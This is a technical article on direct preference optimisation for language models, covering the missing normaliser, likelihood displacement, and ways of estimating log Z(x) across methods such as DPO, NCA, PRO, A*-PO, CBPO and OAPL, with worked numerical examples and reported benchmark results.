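If the data compare response A with B and B with C, the reward difference between A and C follows from the other two differences. The data for one prompt form a graph, with a dot for each response and a line for each comparison. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that if two reward functions give the same difference for every comparison, they can differ only by a constant on each connected part of the graph. If the whole graph is connected, there is only one constant, and the condition that the response probabilities sum to one fixes it. If the graph has k separate parts, there are k constants and the condition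 fixes only one, so k − 1 remain free.

With a finite number of labels, the lines must also run in both directions. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the classical condition for the Bradley–Terry model: however we divide the responses into two groups, each group must have won at least one comparison against the other. Otherwise the fitted gap between the groups grows without limit, as it does in DPO when labels are unanimous. More lines also help with noise, since the bound on estimation error in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shrinks as the graph becomes better connected.

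All of this assumes that differences in reward can describe the preferences. For any three responses A, B and C, the reward differences A minus B, B minus C and C minus A sum to zero, so they cannot all be positive. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, then no policy can fit all three comparisons. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a larger network cannot remove this error.

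### One comparison, many policies

If annotators compare only A and B, the policies (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same loss under DPO, IPO or REBEL, because both make A three times as likely as B. The same is true of every policy (3t, t, 1 − 4t) with t between 0 and 0.25. When t is close to zero, C has nearly all the probability, although no annotator saw it.

Each of these policies is the tilted policy for some value of C's reward. At β = 1, the first is correct if C's reward is 1.8 higher than B's, and the second is correct if the two rewards are equal. If B's reward is 0, the normalisers are 3.3 and 1.7. The single comparison here doesn't determine which normaliser is right. An exact REBEL fit recovers the right one only because its pairs cover all the responses.

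Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, conclude that the KL penalty from which the DPO and IPO losses derive no longer keeps the policy near the reference, and raising β doesn't help. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, show that when each response appears in only one pair, DPO's optima include policies that give almost all the probability to responses outside the dataset. In their analysis, β can slow convergence to such a policy but can't prevent it.

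Reinforcement learning with a reward model is better protected, because it measures the KL penalty on responses from the current policy. If probability moves to C, the model starts to generate C and the penalty rises. The optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference can't exceed the range of the rewards divided by β, which is 10 nats in the running example. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses a bound of this kind to prove that reinforcement learning needs data covering only the policies within that distance of the reference, whereas the guarantee for DPO needs data covering every response. The reward model's estimate of C's reward may still be poor.

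Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the DPO loss also fits a second objective, in which the KL penalty counts only the responses in the dataset. Unseen responses then carry no penalty, so the remaining probability goes to the best of them, with reward r_max. Moving a little probability from it to a response y in the dataset changes the reward by r(x,y) − r_max and the penalty by β(ℓ(y) + 1). These balance when

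ℓ(y) = r(x,y)/β − (r_max/β + 1).

The term in brackets replaces log Z(x). It is the same for every response in the dataset, so it also cancels in the DPO loss. If the best unseen response is at least as good as y, then ℓ(y) is at most −1, and the probability of y falls to at most 37% of its original value. The table applies both formulas to the running example, assuming that at least one correct response is missing from the dataset.

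| Prompt | Correct: log-ratio under the tilted policy | Incorrect: log-ratio under the tilted policy | Correct: log-ratio with the partial penalty | Incorrect: log-ratio with the partial penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | −9.9 | −1 | −11 |
| Hard | 4.6 | −5.4 | −1 | −11 |
| Rare | 8.8 | −1.2 | −1 | −11 |

The difference between a correct and an incorrect response is 10 everywhere, so DPO can't distinguish the two solutions. The second objective at least moves the lost probability to a good response, but DPO's loss contains no information about which unseen response is good, so under DPO the probability could go to any of them.

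### Where training actually goes

Training on a loss that permits a bad policy doesn't necessarily produce one. Suppose every response had its own adjustable score, which the output layer turned into a probability. The DPO gradient for one pair would raise the preferred response's score, lower the other's and leave the rest unchanged, so the preferred response would always gain probability. But in a real network, all responses share the same parameters, so an update on one pair also affects other responses.

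Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied this in about the simplest setting possible. They trained three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to agree or disagree with a statement using a one-token answer. Each run used a single prompt. In every case, the preferred token's probability fell at some point in training, by between 0.21 and 0.96 on average over ten prompts. They use the term "likelihood displacement" for preferred responses becoming less likely while the loss improves.

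Some of these drops in probability were harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". But when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

They explain this using the vector that the network holds for each token. One DPO step moves the network's internal state along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens have similar meanings, most of what their vectors share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token. Any token whose vector points that way gains probability. For longer responses, they use a similarity score called CHES, which is based on the network's internal states as it processes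 the two responses.

Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score by training on groups of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity. The log-probability of preferred responses fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the groups with the lowest scores. Pal and colleagues (2024), who introduced the Smaug models, had earlier attributed this displacement to pairs that differ by only a few edits, such as two maths solutions with one changed step, but edit distance did not predict it in Razin and colleagues' test. Both teams considered similar pairs risky but disagreed on how to measure similarity.

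In the most worrying result, training two chat models to refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues took models that already refused most such requests, sampled two replies to each request and used DPO to train the models to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. The training included no competing goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drop.

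Later work shows that the fall can persist. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts for four passes through the data. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% lost more in each of the next three. The model's win rate against its pre-DPO version was 51.8% after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. They used a weak penalty, β = 0.01, so part of this decline may be ordinary overtraining.

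### Some preferred responses should lose probability

For any policy, the average log-ratio over responses from the reference policy is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is never positive. If the responses in the dataset come from the reference policy, their average log-probability has to fall as soon as training changes the policy. The average for the preferred half can still rise, but the target doesn't always require this.

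On the hard prompt, 98% of pairs sampled from the reference policy contain two incorrect responses. The tilted policy lowers the log-probability of both by 5.4 nats, regardless of which one an annotator prefers. A preferred response should gain probability only if its reward exceeds the soft value, and comparing it with one other response isn't enough to tell whether it does.

A drop in the probability of preferred responses is weak evidence of a fault. We also need to know which responses became more likely instead. In the refusal experiment, harmful replies did. This is much harder to establish in general, and Razin and colleagues note that DPO's good results on general instruction-following suggest displacement is often harmless there.

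Whether a fall counts as displacement also depends on the point it is measured from. In one DPO run, the preferred responses' implicit reward rose early and then fell to about +2. *ACPO* (2026), a method for models that handle images and text, treats this as displacement. But a positive implicit reward means the responses were still more likely than under the reference policy, so the run wouldn't count under Razin and colleagues' definition, which compares the start and end of training.

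### Implicit rewards from different prompts

Dropping the normaliser causes a separate error when a DPO-trained model scores responses to different prompts. In the running example, the implicit reward of a correct answer is 0.01 on the easy prompt, 0.46 on the hard one and 0.88 on the rare one. Unless the reference success rate p is tiny, this reward is close to −β log p, so correct answers rank higher the less often the reference policy succeeds on their prompt. A filter that keeps answers scoring above 0.3 would discard every correct answer to the easy prompt.

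With rewards of only 0 and 1, an exactly trained model at least gives correct answers a positive score and incorrect ones a negative score. Partial credit removes this guarantee. If an answer to the hard prompt earned a reward of 0.7, and such answers were rare enough to leave the soft value at 0.54, it would score 0.16, well above a perfect answer to the easy prompt.

Ordinary reward models have a related weakness. *ResponseRank* gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code, but never poems with code. The offset a reward model learns between the two then depends on how the network happens to generalise. In implicit rewards, the normaliser also adds a systematic bias against prompts that the reference policy already handles well.

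Several papers avoid the problem by comparing only responses to the same prompt. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests reward models, includes β log Z(x) in its formula for the implicit reward but drops it because it is the same for every response to a prompt. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) relies on the same cancellation. This avoids estimating Z(x) but does not make scores comparable across prompts. When no reference model is available, *Reward Auditor* sets π_ref to 1, which adds β log π_ref(y|x) to the score. That term differs between responses, so it can change the ranking even within a prompt.

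Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, rank preference pairs across prompts. For each pair, they subtract the rejected response's implicit reward from the preferred one's, then keep the pairs with the smallest gaps. Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels in the subtraction and the ranking needs no correction. They prefer small gaps because those pairs have a larger weight in the DPO gradient.

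Training on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of tests, which covered four datasets and both reward models and policies. The method is open to doubt because it ranks gaps by signed value, so it first selects pairs where the scoring model disagrees with the label, and some of these labels will be wrong. Length normalisation would restore part of the soft value, but the method also works without it.

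Subtracting the implicit reward of a baseline reply to the same prompt from each response's implicit reward can make single responses comparable across prompts. The other option is to add an estimate of β log Z(x), but this recovers the reward only if training reached the tilted policy. If the probabilities of both responses in a pair have drifted, the implicit reward includes that drift, and even adding the exact normaliser wouldn't remove it.

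### Adding a likelihood term

The simplest remedy for displacement is to add a term that rewards the model for keeping preferred responses likely. Pal and colleagues did this in Smaug. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that Smaug adds a penalty to DPO to keep log-likelihoods high on pairs that differ by small edits. Others add the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred response.

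In the refusal experiment, adding a supervised loss prevented the drop in refusals. Filtering the data worked better. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and refusal rates rose further. The filter takes little compute but discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate dropped again when they kept more.

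A likelihood term helps keep the preferred response's probability from falling but doesn't control where the rest of the probability goes. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a DPO run with such a term in which the preferred responses' implicit reward stayed between −0.07 and 0.05 while that of the rejected ones fell to −14.2. Almost all of the gap between the two rewards came from pushing rejected responses down, and the model still lost ability on some tasks. There was no comparison run without the term, so we can't tell how much displacement it prevented.

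The term also changes the target, because it raises the probability of the preferred response on every prompt, including those where the tilted policy would make both responses less likely. This may be worthwhile when the preferred response is a verified solution, but it is a poor choice when that response is only the better of two bad answers.

### Anchoring absolute likelihoods

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, train each response's log-ratio directly. Their method, NCA, starts from a guessing game. Someone draws a response either from the tilted policy or from the reference policy, with equal chances, and the model must guess which. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from the tilted policy is

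π*/(π* + π_ref) = σ(r/β − log Z(x)).

In NCA, the model's predicted probability is σ(ℓ(y)), where ℓ(y) is the log-ratio, so the loss is minimised when ℓ(y) = r/β − log Z(x). This is the full equation for the tilted policy, including the log Z(x) term that DPO cancels. The NCA loss therefore changes if the log-ratios of both responses fall together.

The drawback is that the normaliser no longer cancels. Chen and colleagues estimate it as the average of exp(r/β) over the K responses available for each prompt, usually four. If one of four responses to the hard prompt is correct, the estimate is about 5,500 instead of 221, and the correct response gets a target log-ratio of 1.4 instead of 4.6. If all four are wrong, the estimate is 1 and the targets are 0 instead of −5.4. These errors can leave responses too close to their starting probabilities or push incorrect ones down too far, but neither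 lets the probability of a correct response collapse.

When only preference labels are available, NCA's target no longer depends on the prompt. For a single labelled pair, the loss is lowest when the preferred response's log-ratio, times a scaling coefficient, equals log 2. NCA then anchors the likelihood at a fixed level with no particular connection to Z(x).

Chen and colleagues compared this pairwise version with DPO on eight reasoning, coding and maths benchmarks. The table gives the average scores.

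| Model | Before | After DPO | After NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

NCA raised the smaller model's score by 11 points, but that model, unlike the larger one, had not yet been trained on the dataset's preferred solutions. Some of the gain may come from learning those solutions, which ordinary fine-tuning would also provide. On the larger model, NCA added 1.6 points and DPO subtracted 6.2, so NCA's main benefit there was avoiding the drop seen with DPO. Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for maths and coding, where good answers are scarce, and think DPO may be better for tasks such as summarisation.

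### Restoring the missing regulariser

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the problem, which they call likelihood underdetermination, to one part of the DPO loss. Write Δ for the difference between two implicit rewards. Then

log σ(Δ) = Δ/2 − log(2 cosh(Δ/2)).

The last term is the same for Δ and −Δ, so it doesn't depend on which response won. Averaged over all pairs, the DPO loss therefore splits into two parts. The first raises or lowers each response's log-probability according to how often it wins. The second penalises any difference between implicit rewards regardless of the labels, so over the full set of responses it is smallest only at the reference policy.

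The second part is a regulariser that needs no annotators, but standard DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs, where a shift shared by both responses doesn't affect it. Guo and colleagues' method, PRO, computes it over all responses by treating those outside the dataset as a single "hyper response". The probability of the hyper response is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, so PRO requires no extra sampling.

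For preference pairs, one version of PRO is equivalent to DPO with artificial ties added between each labelled response and the hyper response. In the earlier example of A, B and C, suppose the reference is uniform, β = 1 and three-quarters of annotators prefer A to B. Any policy in which A is three times as likely as B is then optimal under DPO. If PRO gives the three pairs equal weight, it has a single optimum, about (0.45, 0.23, 0.32). The ties determine C's probability, but they also reduce the ratio of A to B from 3 to about 2.

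In a language model, the labelled responses together have almost no probability, so the hyper response's log-ratio stays close to zero. PRO therefore works much like a direct anchor, pulling each labelled response's log-ratio towards zero on every prompt, whatever the value of Z(x).

With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, DPO's responses became much longer during training and its win rate fell, while PRO's length and win rate stayed steady. With Mistral-7B and the best β for each method, PRO scored 20.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, compared with 18.4% for DPO and 17.2% for NCA. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, PRO scored 29.0%, NCA 26.4% and DPO 19.2%. On some other benchmarks the methods were about equal. PRO adds a second setting, the weight of the regulariser. In a test with 99% of the good examples removed, raising this weight from 2.5 to 17.5 increased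 the win rate from 6% to 57%.

Another way to restore the regulariser is to measure it on fresh samples. HyPO, the method proposed in *The Importance of Online Data*, keeps the DPO loss on the existing pairs and adds a KL penalty on responses from the current policy. This penalises drift to unseen responses wherever it occurs and is closest to the original objective. But it loses much of DPO's convenience, because generating text is 10 to 100 times slower than training on it, according to Guo and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues avoid sampling by adding a likelihood term on the data that trained the reference model. Their method doesn't need the reference model in memory, but it needs that training data, which developers often don't publish.

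Pipano and colleagues change the penalty. The KL penalty adds a term π_ref · t log t for each response, where t is the response's probability divided by its reference probability. This term alone is lowest at t = 1/e, the source of the 37%. They replace t log t with ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1. In their summarisation test, the win rate of the resulting loss, SquaredPO, stayed at about 51% through all four passes, while DPO's fell to 34.7%. A 50% win rate means no improvement on the starting model, so SquaredPO prevented damage but improved the model little. Its optimum is no longer the tilted policy, and one comparison still provides only one equation for two unknown probabilities. Their condition on the penalty is necessary for preventing displacement, but they don't prove that it is sufficient.

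More comparisons would address the cause directly. Fisch and colleagues first train a reward model, then train the policy to match the differences between the reward model's scores, as REBEL does. The reward model can score any pair, so unlabelled responses can be added to the graph without further annotation. This method performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and better on biased data. However, the policy also learns the reward model's mistakes, so they also propose a cautious version that optimises against several plausible reward models at once.

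## How accurately can the normaliser be estimated, and when does an error matter?

Losses built on pairs or groups cancel the normaliser, but they need at least two responses to the same prompt. A method that trains on one response at a time needs a value for log Z(x). Since Z(x) is an average over the reference model's responses, the obvious approach is to sample some responses and average over those.

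### The log-mean-exp estimate

Sample N responses from the reference policy, score each one, and compute

Ẑ(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ exp(r(x,yᵢ)/β).

The estimate of the normaliser is Ẑ(x), and β log Ẑ(x) estimates the soft value. This is the log-mean-exp estimate.

Ẑ(x) is an unbiased estimate of Z(x) for any N, but its logarithm is too low on average. The logarithm curves downwards, so the average of several logarithms is below the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). With a single sample, the estimate β log exp(r/β) is just r, so its average is the mean reward. On the hard prompt the mean reward is 0.01, while the soft value is 0.54. With more samples, the average estimate rises towards the soft value.

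Eight reference responses are too few to estimate log Z accurately on the hard prompt. All eight are wrong 92% of the time (0.99⁸). Every term in the sum is then exp(0) = 1, so log Ẑ is 0, while the true log Z is 5.4. If one of the eight is correct, Ẑ is 2,754 and log Ẑ is 7.9. Log Ẑ cannot take any value between 0 and 7.9, so it is always wrong by at least 2.5 nats, and its average is 0.61.

A standard approximation for the size of the bias uses the relative variance v, the variance of exp(r/β) divided by Z². Write Ẑ = Z(1 + δ), where δ has mean zero and variance v/N. Then

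log Ẑ = log Z + log(1 + δ) ≈ log Z + δ − δ²/2.

The mean of δ is zero and the mean of δ² is v/N, so the estimate is too low by about v/(2N) on average. By the same reasoning, its standard deviation is about the square root of v/N. The table applies both formulas to the running example.

| Prompt | True log Z | Chance that all 8 samples fail | Average estimate from 8 samples | Average according to the formula | Samples for a standard deviation of 0.1 |
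|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9.89 | 1 in 100 million | 9.89 | 9.89 | 11 |
| Hard | 5.40 | 92% | 0.61 | −0.73 | 9,800 |
| Rare | 1.16 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −294 | 473,000 |

On the easy prompt, the formula predicts a bias of 0.007, and the exact figure is 0.008. On the other two, it predicts a negative average for log Ẑ, which is impossible because every term in Ẑ is at least 1. The expansion assumes that δ is small, but on the hard prompt δ is either −0.995 or at least 11, and the series for log(1 + δ) diverges when δ is above 1. The approximation becomes useful only when N is well above v, which for the hard prompt means several hundred samples.

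The rare prompt needs the most samples, but using only eight gives a smaller error there than on the hard prompt. With eight samples, the estimate is almost always 0 on both prompts, while the true value is 1.16 on the rare prompt and 5.4 on the hard one.

*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the method CBPO, replaces the approximation with a bound that holds for any N. The bias is at most the variance of exp(r/β) divided by 2Na², where a is the smallest value exp(r/β) can take. The proof uses the same expansion but keeps the remainder exact, and a² replaces Z². With rewards of 0 and 1, a is 1, so the bound can be very loose. At the paper's settings of β = 0.2 and 24 samples, the bound is 4.5 nats on the hard prompt, where log Z is only 0.91 and the actual bias is 0.47. On the easy prompt, the bound is 41 nats and the actual bias is about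 0.002. The bound establishes that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but a developer can't use it to decide whether 24 samples are enough.

### How many samples are enough?

For some reward distributions, no feasible number of samples is enough. Matrenok and colleagues calculated that normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ give a relative variance of exp(σ²/β²) − 1, which is about exp(100) when σ = 1 and β = 0.1. They conclude that a reasonable estimate would take about 10^40 samples per prompt, although exp(100) is closer to 10^43.

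Matrenok and colleagues' derivation treats the logarithm as a straight line near Z, which they note is valid only when N is far above exp(σ²/β²). It therefore gives the number of samples at which the noise becomes small. A rough estimate should need fewer, and we can work out how many from the tail of the reward distribution. The tilted policy's rewards are also normally distributed, with the same spread, but their mean is σ²/β higher. Here that is ten standard deviations above the reference mean, so half of Z comes from responses with rewards at least that high. The reference policy produces such a response about once in 10^23 attempts, so even a rough estimate is infeasible. Their own method avoids the problem by transforming the reward so that Z has a known value.

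Rewards with a firm upper limit are much less severe, because no unseen response can contribute more than exp(1/β). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the relative variance can't exceed

(exp(1/β) − 1)² / (4 exp(1/β)),

which is close to exp(1/β)/4 when β is small. The worst case is a reward of 0 or 1 with a success rate near exp(−1/β), the tilted policy's changeover point. The limit is 5,500 at β = 0.1, 37 at β = 0.2, 1.4 at β = 0.5 and 0.27 at β = 1. Eight samples are therefore reasonable at β = 0.5 or above and hopeless on some prompts at β = 0.1.

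Matrenok and colleagues suggest that when rewards take only a few values, counting how often each one occurs gives an easier and more reliable estimate of Z. For the original 0/1 reward, however, substituting the observed success rate for p in 1 − p + p · exp(1/β) gives exactly Ẑ, so a sample with no successes still gives a log Z estimate of 0.

The samples must also come from the model's full distribution. Developers often generate text with top-p sampling, which discards the least likely next tokens at each step. Cheng and colleagues show that Ẑ then converges to the normaliser of the truncated model, and that more samples don't remove the difference. They therefore sample without truncation.

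### Why on-policy training tolerates a wrong estimate

Suppose log Ẑ(x) is wrong by ε. The pointwise regression loss for one response is then

(ℓ(y) − r(x,y)/β + log Z(x) + ε)²,

where ℓ(y) is again the log-ratio. Its gradient contains the extra term 2ε ∇log π(y|x). The vector ∇log π(y|x), called the score, is the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely.

If the response comes from the current policy, the average score is zero:

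Σ_y π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all responses cannot rise at once, so an update that weights every response equally averages to zero. The error ε therefore adds noise to individual updates but does not change their average direction. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used this fact to justify subtracting from the reward a baseline that depends only on the prompt.

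The identity requires that the response come from the current policy, that the estimate not depend on that response, and that the optimiser treat the estimate as a constant. Under these conditions, the average gradient of the regression is proportional to the gradient of the original KL-penalised objective, so we could set log Ẑ to zero on every prompt and still train towards the tilted policy.

A*-PO relies on this kind of training. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, first sample eight reference responses to every training prompt and store the estimated soft value V̂(x). They then train on one fresh response per prompt, with the loss

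(β ℓ(y) − r(x,y) + V̂(x))².

The first stage needs no gradients and runs in parallel. The second needs neither a group of responses nor a separate network to estimate values. With a 7-billion-parameter model on competition maths problems, both stages together took 11 hours, compared with about 20 each for PPO and GRPO. A*-PO scored 76.2% on the MATH500 test, and the other methods scored between 73.2% and 74.6%. On smaller models, A*-PO was about as accurate as the alternatives and still faster.

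Brantley and colleagues estimate the value at a temperature of ½ but train the policy at 0.001, so V̂ isn't the soft value of the objective that the second stage optimises. On the hard prompt, the exact soft value is 0.03 at a temperature of ½ and 0.995 at 0.001. For the policy's objective, V̂ is therefore off by nearly the whole difference in reward between a correct and an incorrect answer. This error is acceptable in on-policy training because V̂ is only a baseline there.

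How much the estimate matters differs between two of their theorems. The main theorem covers a general class of algorithms that can reuse losses from earlier rounds. It requires the reference success rate on every prompt to be above some minimum, and its bound includes an error term that shrinks with the fourth root of N, so halving that term takes 16 times as many samples. The second theorem covers plain gradient descent on fresh responses, for a simple type of policy whose log-probabilities are linear in its parameters before normalisation. It doesn't require a minimum success rate, and its bound doesn't depend on N, as we would expect from the identity.

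### Noise still matters

Brantley and colleagues also varied N from 1 to 32 with a 3-billion-parameter model. Training reward rose almost steadily with N, while accuracy on MATH500 began to level off at N = 8. If the estimate affects only the noise in training, that noise evidently affected the results. The estimate also matters because A*-PO takes a few gradient steps on each batch, so after the first step the responses come from a slightly outdated model.

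Rafailov and colleagues had made the same point about PPO and other actor-critic methods, which train a value network (the critic) alongside the policy. They observe that omitting β log Z(x) does not change the optimum but could give the gradient high variance and make learning unstable. Earlier projects had subtracted the reward of a human-written answer to the same prompt, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as essentially a one-sample estimate of the normalising term.

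The exact soft value doesn't always minimise noise. Each on-policy update multiplies the score by the weight r − β ℓ − V̂. If the score has roughly the same norm for all responses, the noise depends on the average squared weight. The table gives this average for the hard prompt at β = 0.1.

| Value subtracted | At the start of training | At the tilted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact soft value, 0.54 | 0.29 | 0 |
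| Failed estimate, 0 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

At the start, nearly every response is wrong and has a reward of 0, so subtracting 0.54 gives each one a large weight for no benefit. At the tilted policy, the exact value makes every weight zero and training stops, whereas the failed estimate leaves a constant nonzero weight that persists.

This helps explain why a fairly high temperature works well for the value estimate. Like the soft value, the estimate moves from the best reward towards the mean as the temperature rises. Brantley and colleagues found that lowering the temperature from infinity improved accuracy until the temperature reached about 1/8. They suggest that still lower temperatures give values higher than the model can achieve.

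They also tried dropping every prompt on which all N samples failed. With N = 8, this shortened training by 28% and gave the highest accuracy in the comparison. The filter would discard the hard prompt 92% of the time. When it kept the prompt, at least one of the eight samples must have succeeded, so the estimate would be too high (at least 0.29 instead of 0.03 at a temperature of ½). On-policy training tolerates this error too, but the selection would bias a method that trained on stored data.

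A term with an average of zero can still ruin training. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, found this with an objective that also contains a log-mean-exp. For some settings, the gradient gave every response in a group nearly the same large negative coefficient, plus a small part that depended on its reward. The shared part averages to zero over many samples but not within one group. Without the baseline that removes it, the model's word choices became random and its answers became gibberish.

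### Off-policy, the error changes the target

If the responses come from a different policy μ, their average score under π is no longer zero. Expanding the squared loss shows what the error does. Averaged over responses from μ,

loss with the error = exact loss − 2ε · KL(μ‖π) + a constant.

An estimate that is too low makes ε negative, so the loss gains a penalty for moving away from μ. The policy then imitates the training data, including the wrong answers, more than it should. An estimate that is too high rewards the policy for moving away from the data.

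Regression gives each response a target probability of π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β)/Ẑ(x), and these targets sum to Z(x)/Ẑ(x) over all responses. With eight sampled responses to the hard prompt and β = 0.1, the sum is 221 if all eight fail and 0.08 if one succeeds. No policy can match the targets in either case, because its probabilities must sum to 1.

When the targets sum to 221, the policy must fall short of some of them, and the training data determine which. If the data are an unlimited supply of reference responses, 1% of them correct, the best fit has a success rate of about 22%, compared with 99.6% for the tilted policy. Incorrect responses make up 99% of the data and have a target log-ratio of 0, so the loss mostly keeps their probabilities near the reference values.

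When the targets sum to 0.08, the model must still assign the remaining 0.92 of the probability to some responses. The loss increases least when that probability goes to responses that almost never appear in the data, whatever their quality. This resembles the drift in DPO, but the cause here is a wrong normaliser rather than a missing one.

CBPO is the clearest test of these effects because Cheng and colleagues train on responses from many sources. Their buffer contains right and wrong worked solutions from a stronger model, reference responses, and everything the policy has generated so far. The same regression loss applies to all of them because a response's target doesn't depend on which model wrote it. Before training, they sample 24 reference responses per prompt, compute log Ẑ from them, and keep it fixed throughout.

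With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, CBPO averaged 44.6% on four maths benchmarks, compared with 42.2% for the conventional sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Keeping old responses in the buffer accounted for 1.5 points of CBPO's score, which suggests that the benefit of off-policy data justifies estimating Z.

They then varied the number of samples behind the estimate while holding the training data and schedule constant.

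| Reference samples per prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 | 42.4% |
| 16 | 44.2% |
| 24 | 44.6% |
| 32 | 45.3% |

Only log Ẑ differed between these runs, so the difference of almost three points came from how accurately it was estimated. Repeating the main experiment with five random seeds gave a standard deviation of about 0.02 points, far too small to explain the difference. Accuracy was still rising at 32 samples, whereas A*-PO levelled off at about eight. This difference between the methods fits the theory, but they also estimate the value at different temperatures, and the estimate is much noisier at β = 0.2 than at ½.

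Improving the estimate leaves less of the computing budget for training data. With 40 responses per prompt, Cheng and colleagues got their best result by using 24 reference responses for the estimate and 16 from the policy being trained. Moving eight more responses to the estimate lowered accuracy from 44.6% to 42.3%, but it also delayed the start of training, so the split isn't the only cause.

A frozen estimate also makes the policy train from beginning to end on the error from one set of N samples, whereas the bias of log Ẑ is the average error over many possible sets. Cheng and colleagues note that their guarantee for the final policy depends on the typical size of the error, which shrinks only as 1/√N. Quadrupling N reduces the bias to a quarter but the typical error only to half.

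### When the same samples supply the estimate and the training data

Computing log Ẑ from the same group of responses used for training breaks the condition that the estimate be independent of the response, even when every response is on-policy. This reuse is convenient because many systems already sample such a group.

A response in the group contributes exp(r/β)/N to Ẑ, so Ẑ can't be smaller than that. It follows that

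r/β − log Ẑ ≤ log N.

In a group of N responses, no response can have a target log-ratio above log N, which is 2.1 for a group of eight. Under the tilted policy, the log-ratio for a correct answer is 4.6 on the hard prompt and 8.8 on the rare one. Those targets are possible only with a group of at least 100 responses for the hard prompt and about 6,900 for the rare one.

Estimating the normaliser from the same samples used for the update can greatly shrink the average update. At the start of training on the hard prompt, with β = 0.1 and groups of eight, a lone correct response has a weight of 2.1. With an independent estimate, its weight would be 10 minus a baseline whose contribution to the update averages to zero. Summed over all possible groups, sharing the samples removes 74% of the average push towards correct answers on the hard prompt, 79% on the rare prompt and 1.5% on the easy one.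 This implicitly reweights the prompts, giving less weight to those with the most to learn. Subtracting the group's mean reward also shrinks the update, but by the same 12.5% on every prompt, which a slightly higher learning rate can offset.

A leave-one-out estimate avoids the problem by computing log Ẑ for each response from the other N − 1 members of the group. The estimate is then independent of the response it applies to, so on-policy training regains the correct average direction. In the example, the only correct response gets a weight of 10, because the other seven all failed and their log Ẑ is 0. Cheng and colleagues, who also train on the reference responses used in their estimate, derive the extra error that this reuse causes. It shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and leaving each response out of its own estimate removes it. The leave-one-out estimate is still too low on average, slightly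 more so than before because it uses one fewer sample, and this still matters off-policy.

Raising the temperature of the estimate is a cruder remedy. At a temperature of 1, sharing the samples reduces the average push by 19% on the hard and rare prompts and by 9% on the easy one.

OAPL, a successor to A*-PO, uses this setting. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) designed it in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* for systems in which one copy of the model generates text while another trains. OAPL updates the generating copy only every 50 training steps for maths and about every 400 for code, so it lags behind the trained copy. Between updates, the lagging copy is also the reference policy. OAPL uses the same eight responses per prompt to train the model and to estimate the normaliser. It discards all stored responses at each update so that an estimate never mixes samples from different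 policies.

Ritter and colleagues point out that the estimate converges to the true value as the group grows, provided the model sometimes solves the prompt. This is correct, but it gives little assurance with eight samples. The temperatures matter more. OAPL uses a temperature of 1 to estimate the value and 0.001 for the policy. With 0/1 rewards, a log-mean-exp at a temperature of 1 exceeds the group's mean reward by at most about 0.12. The method therefore subtracts something close to the mean reward, although the paper presents estimating the soft value as what distinguishes it from methods that use such baselines.

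An exact soft value at the policy's temperature would probably work worse. It would be 0.995 on the hard prompt, so a correct response would start with a weight of 0.005 and an incorrect one with −0.995. Training would almost entirely lower the probability of wrong answers from an old copy of the model, with little control over where that probability went. According to the formula for off-policy error, OAPL's lower value adds a pull towards the old copy. This may be partly why OAPL's outputs stayed varied during training while GRPO's narrowed.

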